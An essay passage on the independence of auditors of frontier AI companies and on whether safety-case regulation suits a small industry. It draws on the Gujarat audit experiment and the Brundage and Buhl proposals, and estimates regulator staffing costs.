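Private auditors could do some of this work, but an auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. In the American Common Criteria scheme, companies chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products. Every product evaluated by 2004 had passed, though this may be partly because companies fixed flaws during evaluation.

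Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of changing who paid the auditors.

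Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI companies to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and an official body to check the auditors' work. They call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors.

One possibility is a compulsory levy on developers, which a public body could use to hire the auditors. Ten developers paying $5 million a year each would raise $50 million. Developers would still pay for the audits, as nuclear and drug companies pay for regulators' reviews, but they could not choose their auditors.

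An evaluator funded by donations does not depend on the company's money, but the company can still influence it. METR, for example, does not charge developers for its evaluations, yet it needs their permission to see confidential evidence.

### Whether a small industry is easier to regulate

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues argued that safety cases suit frontier AI partly because so few companies develop it. Reviewing a safety case takes more skilled judgement than checking whether a company followed a list of rules, but a regulator with few cases can review each one promptly and thoroughly. The developers can also afford to prepare safety cases.

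If ten developers each released four major models a year, they would produce 40 safety cases a year. If each case took ten reviewers three months, the regulator would need 100 reviewers, who would cost about $30 million a year, assuming $300,000 each. If each case took as much work as the FAA put into the 737 MAX, the regulator would need about 2,400 reviewers and $730 million a year. The developers could pay that, but finding 2,400 qualified people who did not already work for them would be much harder.

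A small industry also makes regulatory capture easier. Buhl and colleagues warn that judging individual cases may leave more room for favours, and that a regulator may not build its own expertise if developers always propose the methods. With only a few developers, most available experts will have worked for one of them or hope to. Rejecting a single safety case could also remove a large share of the market's most capable models, so a government that depends on those models for its economy or defence may press the regulator to accept the case.
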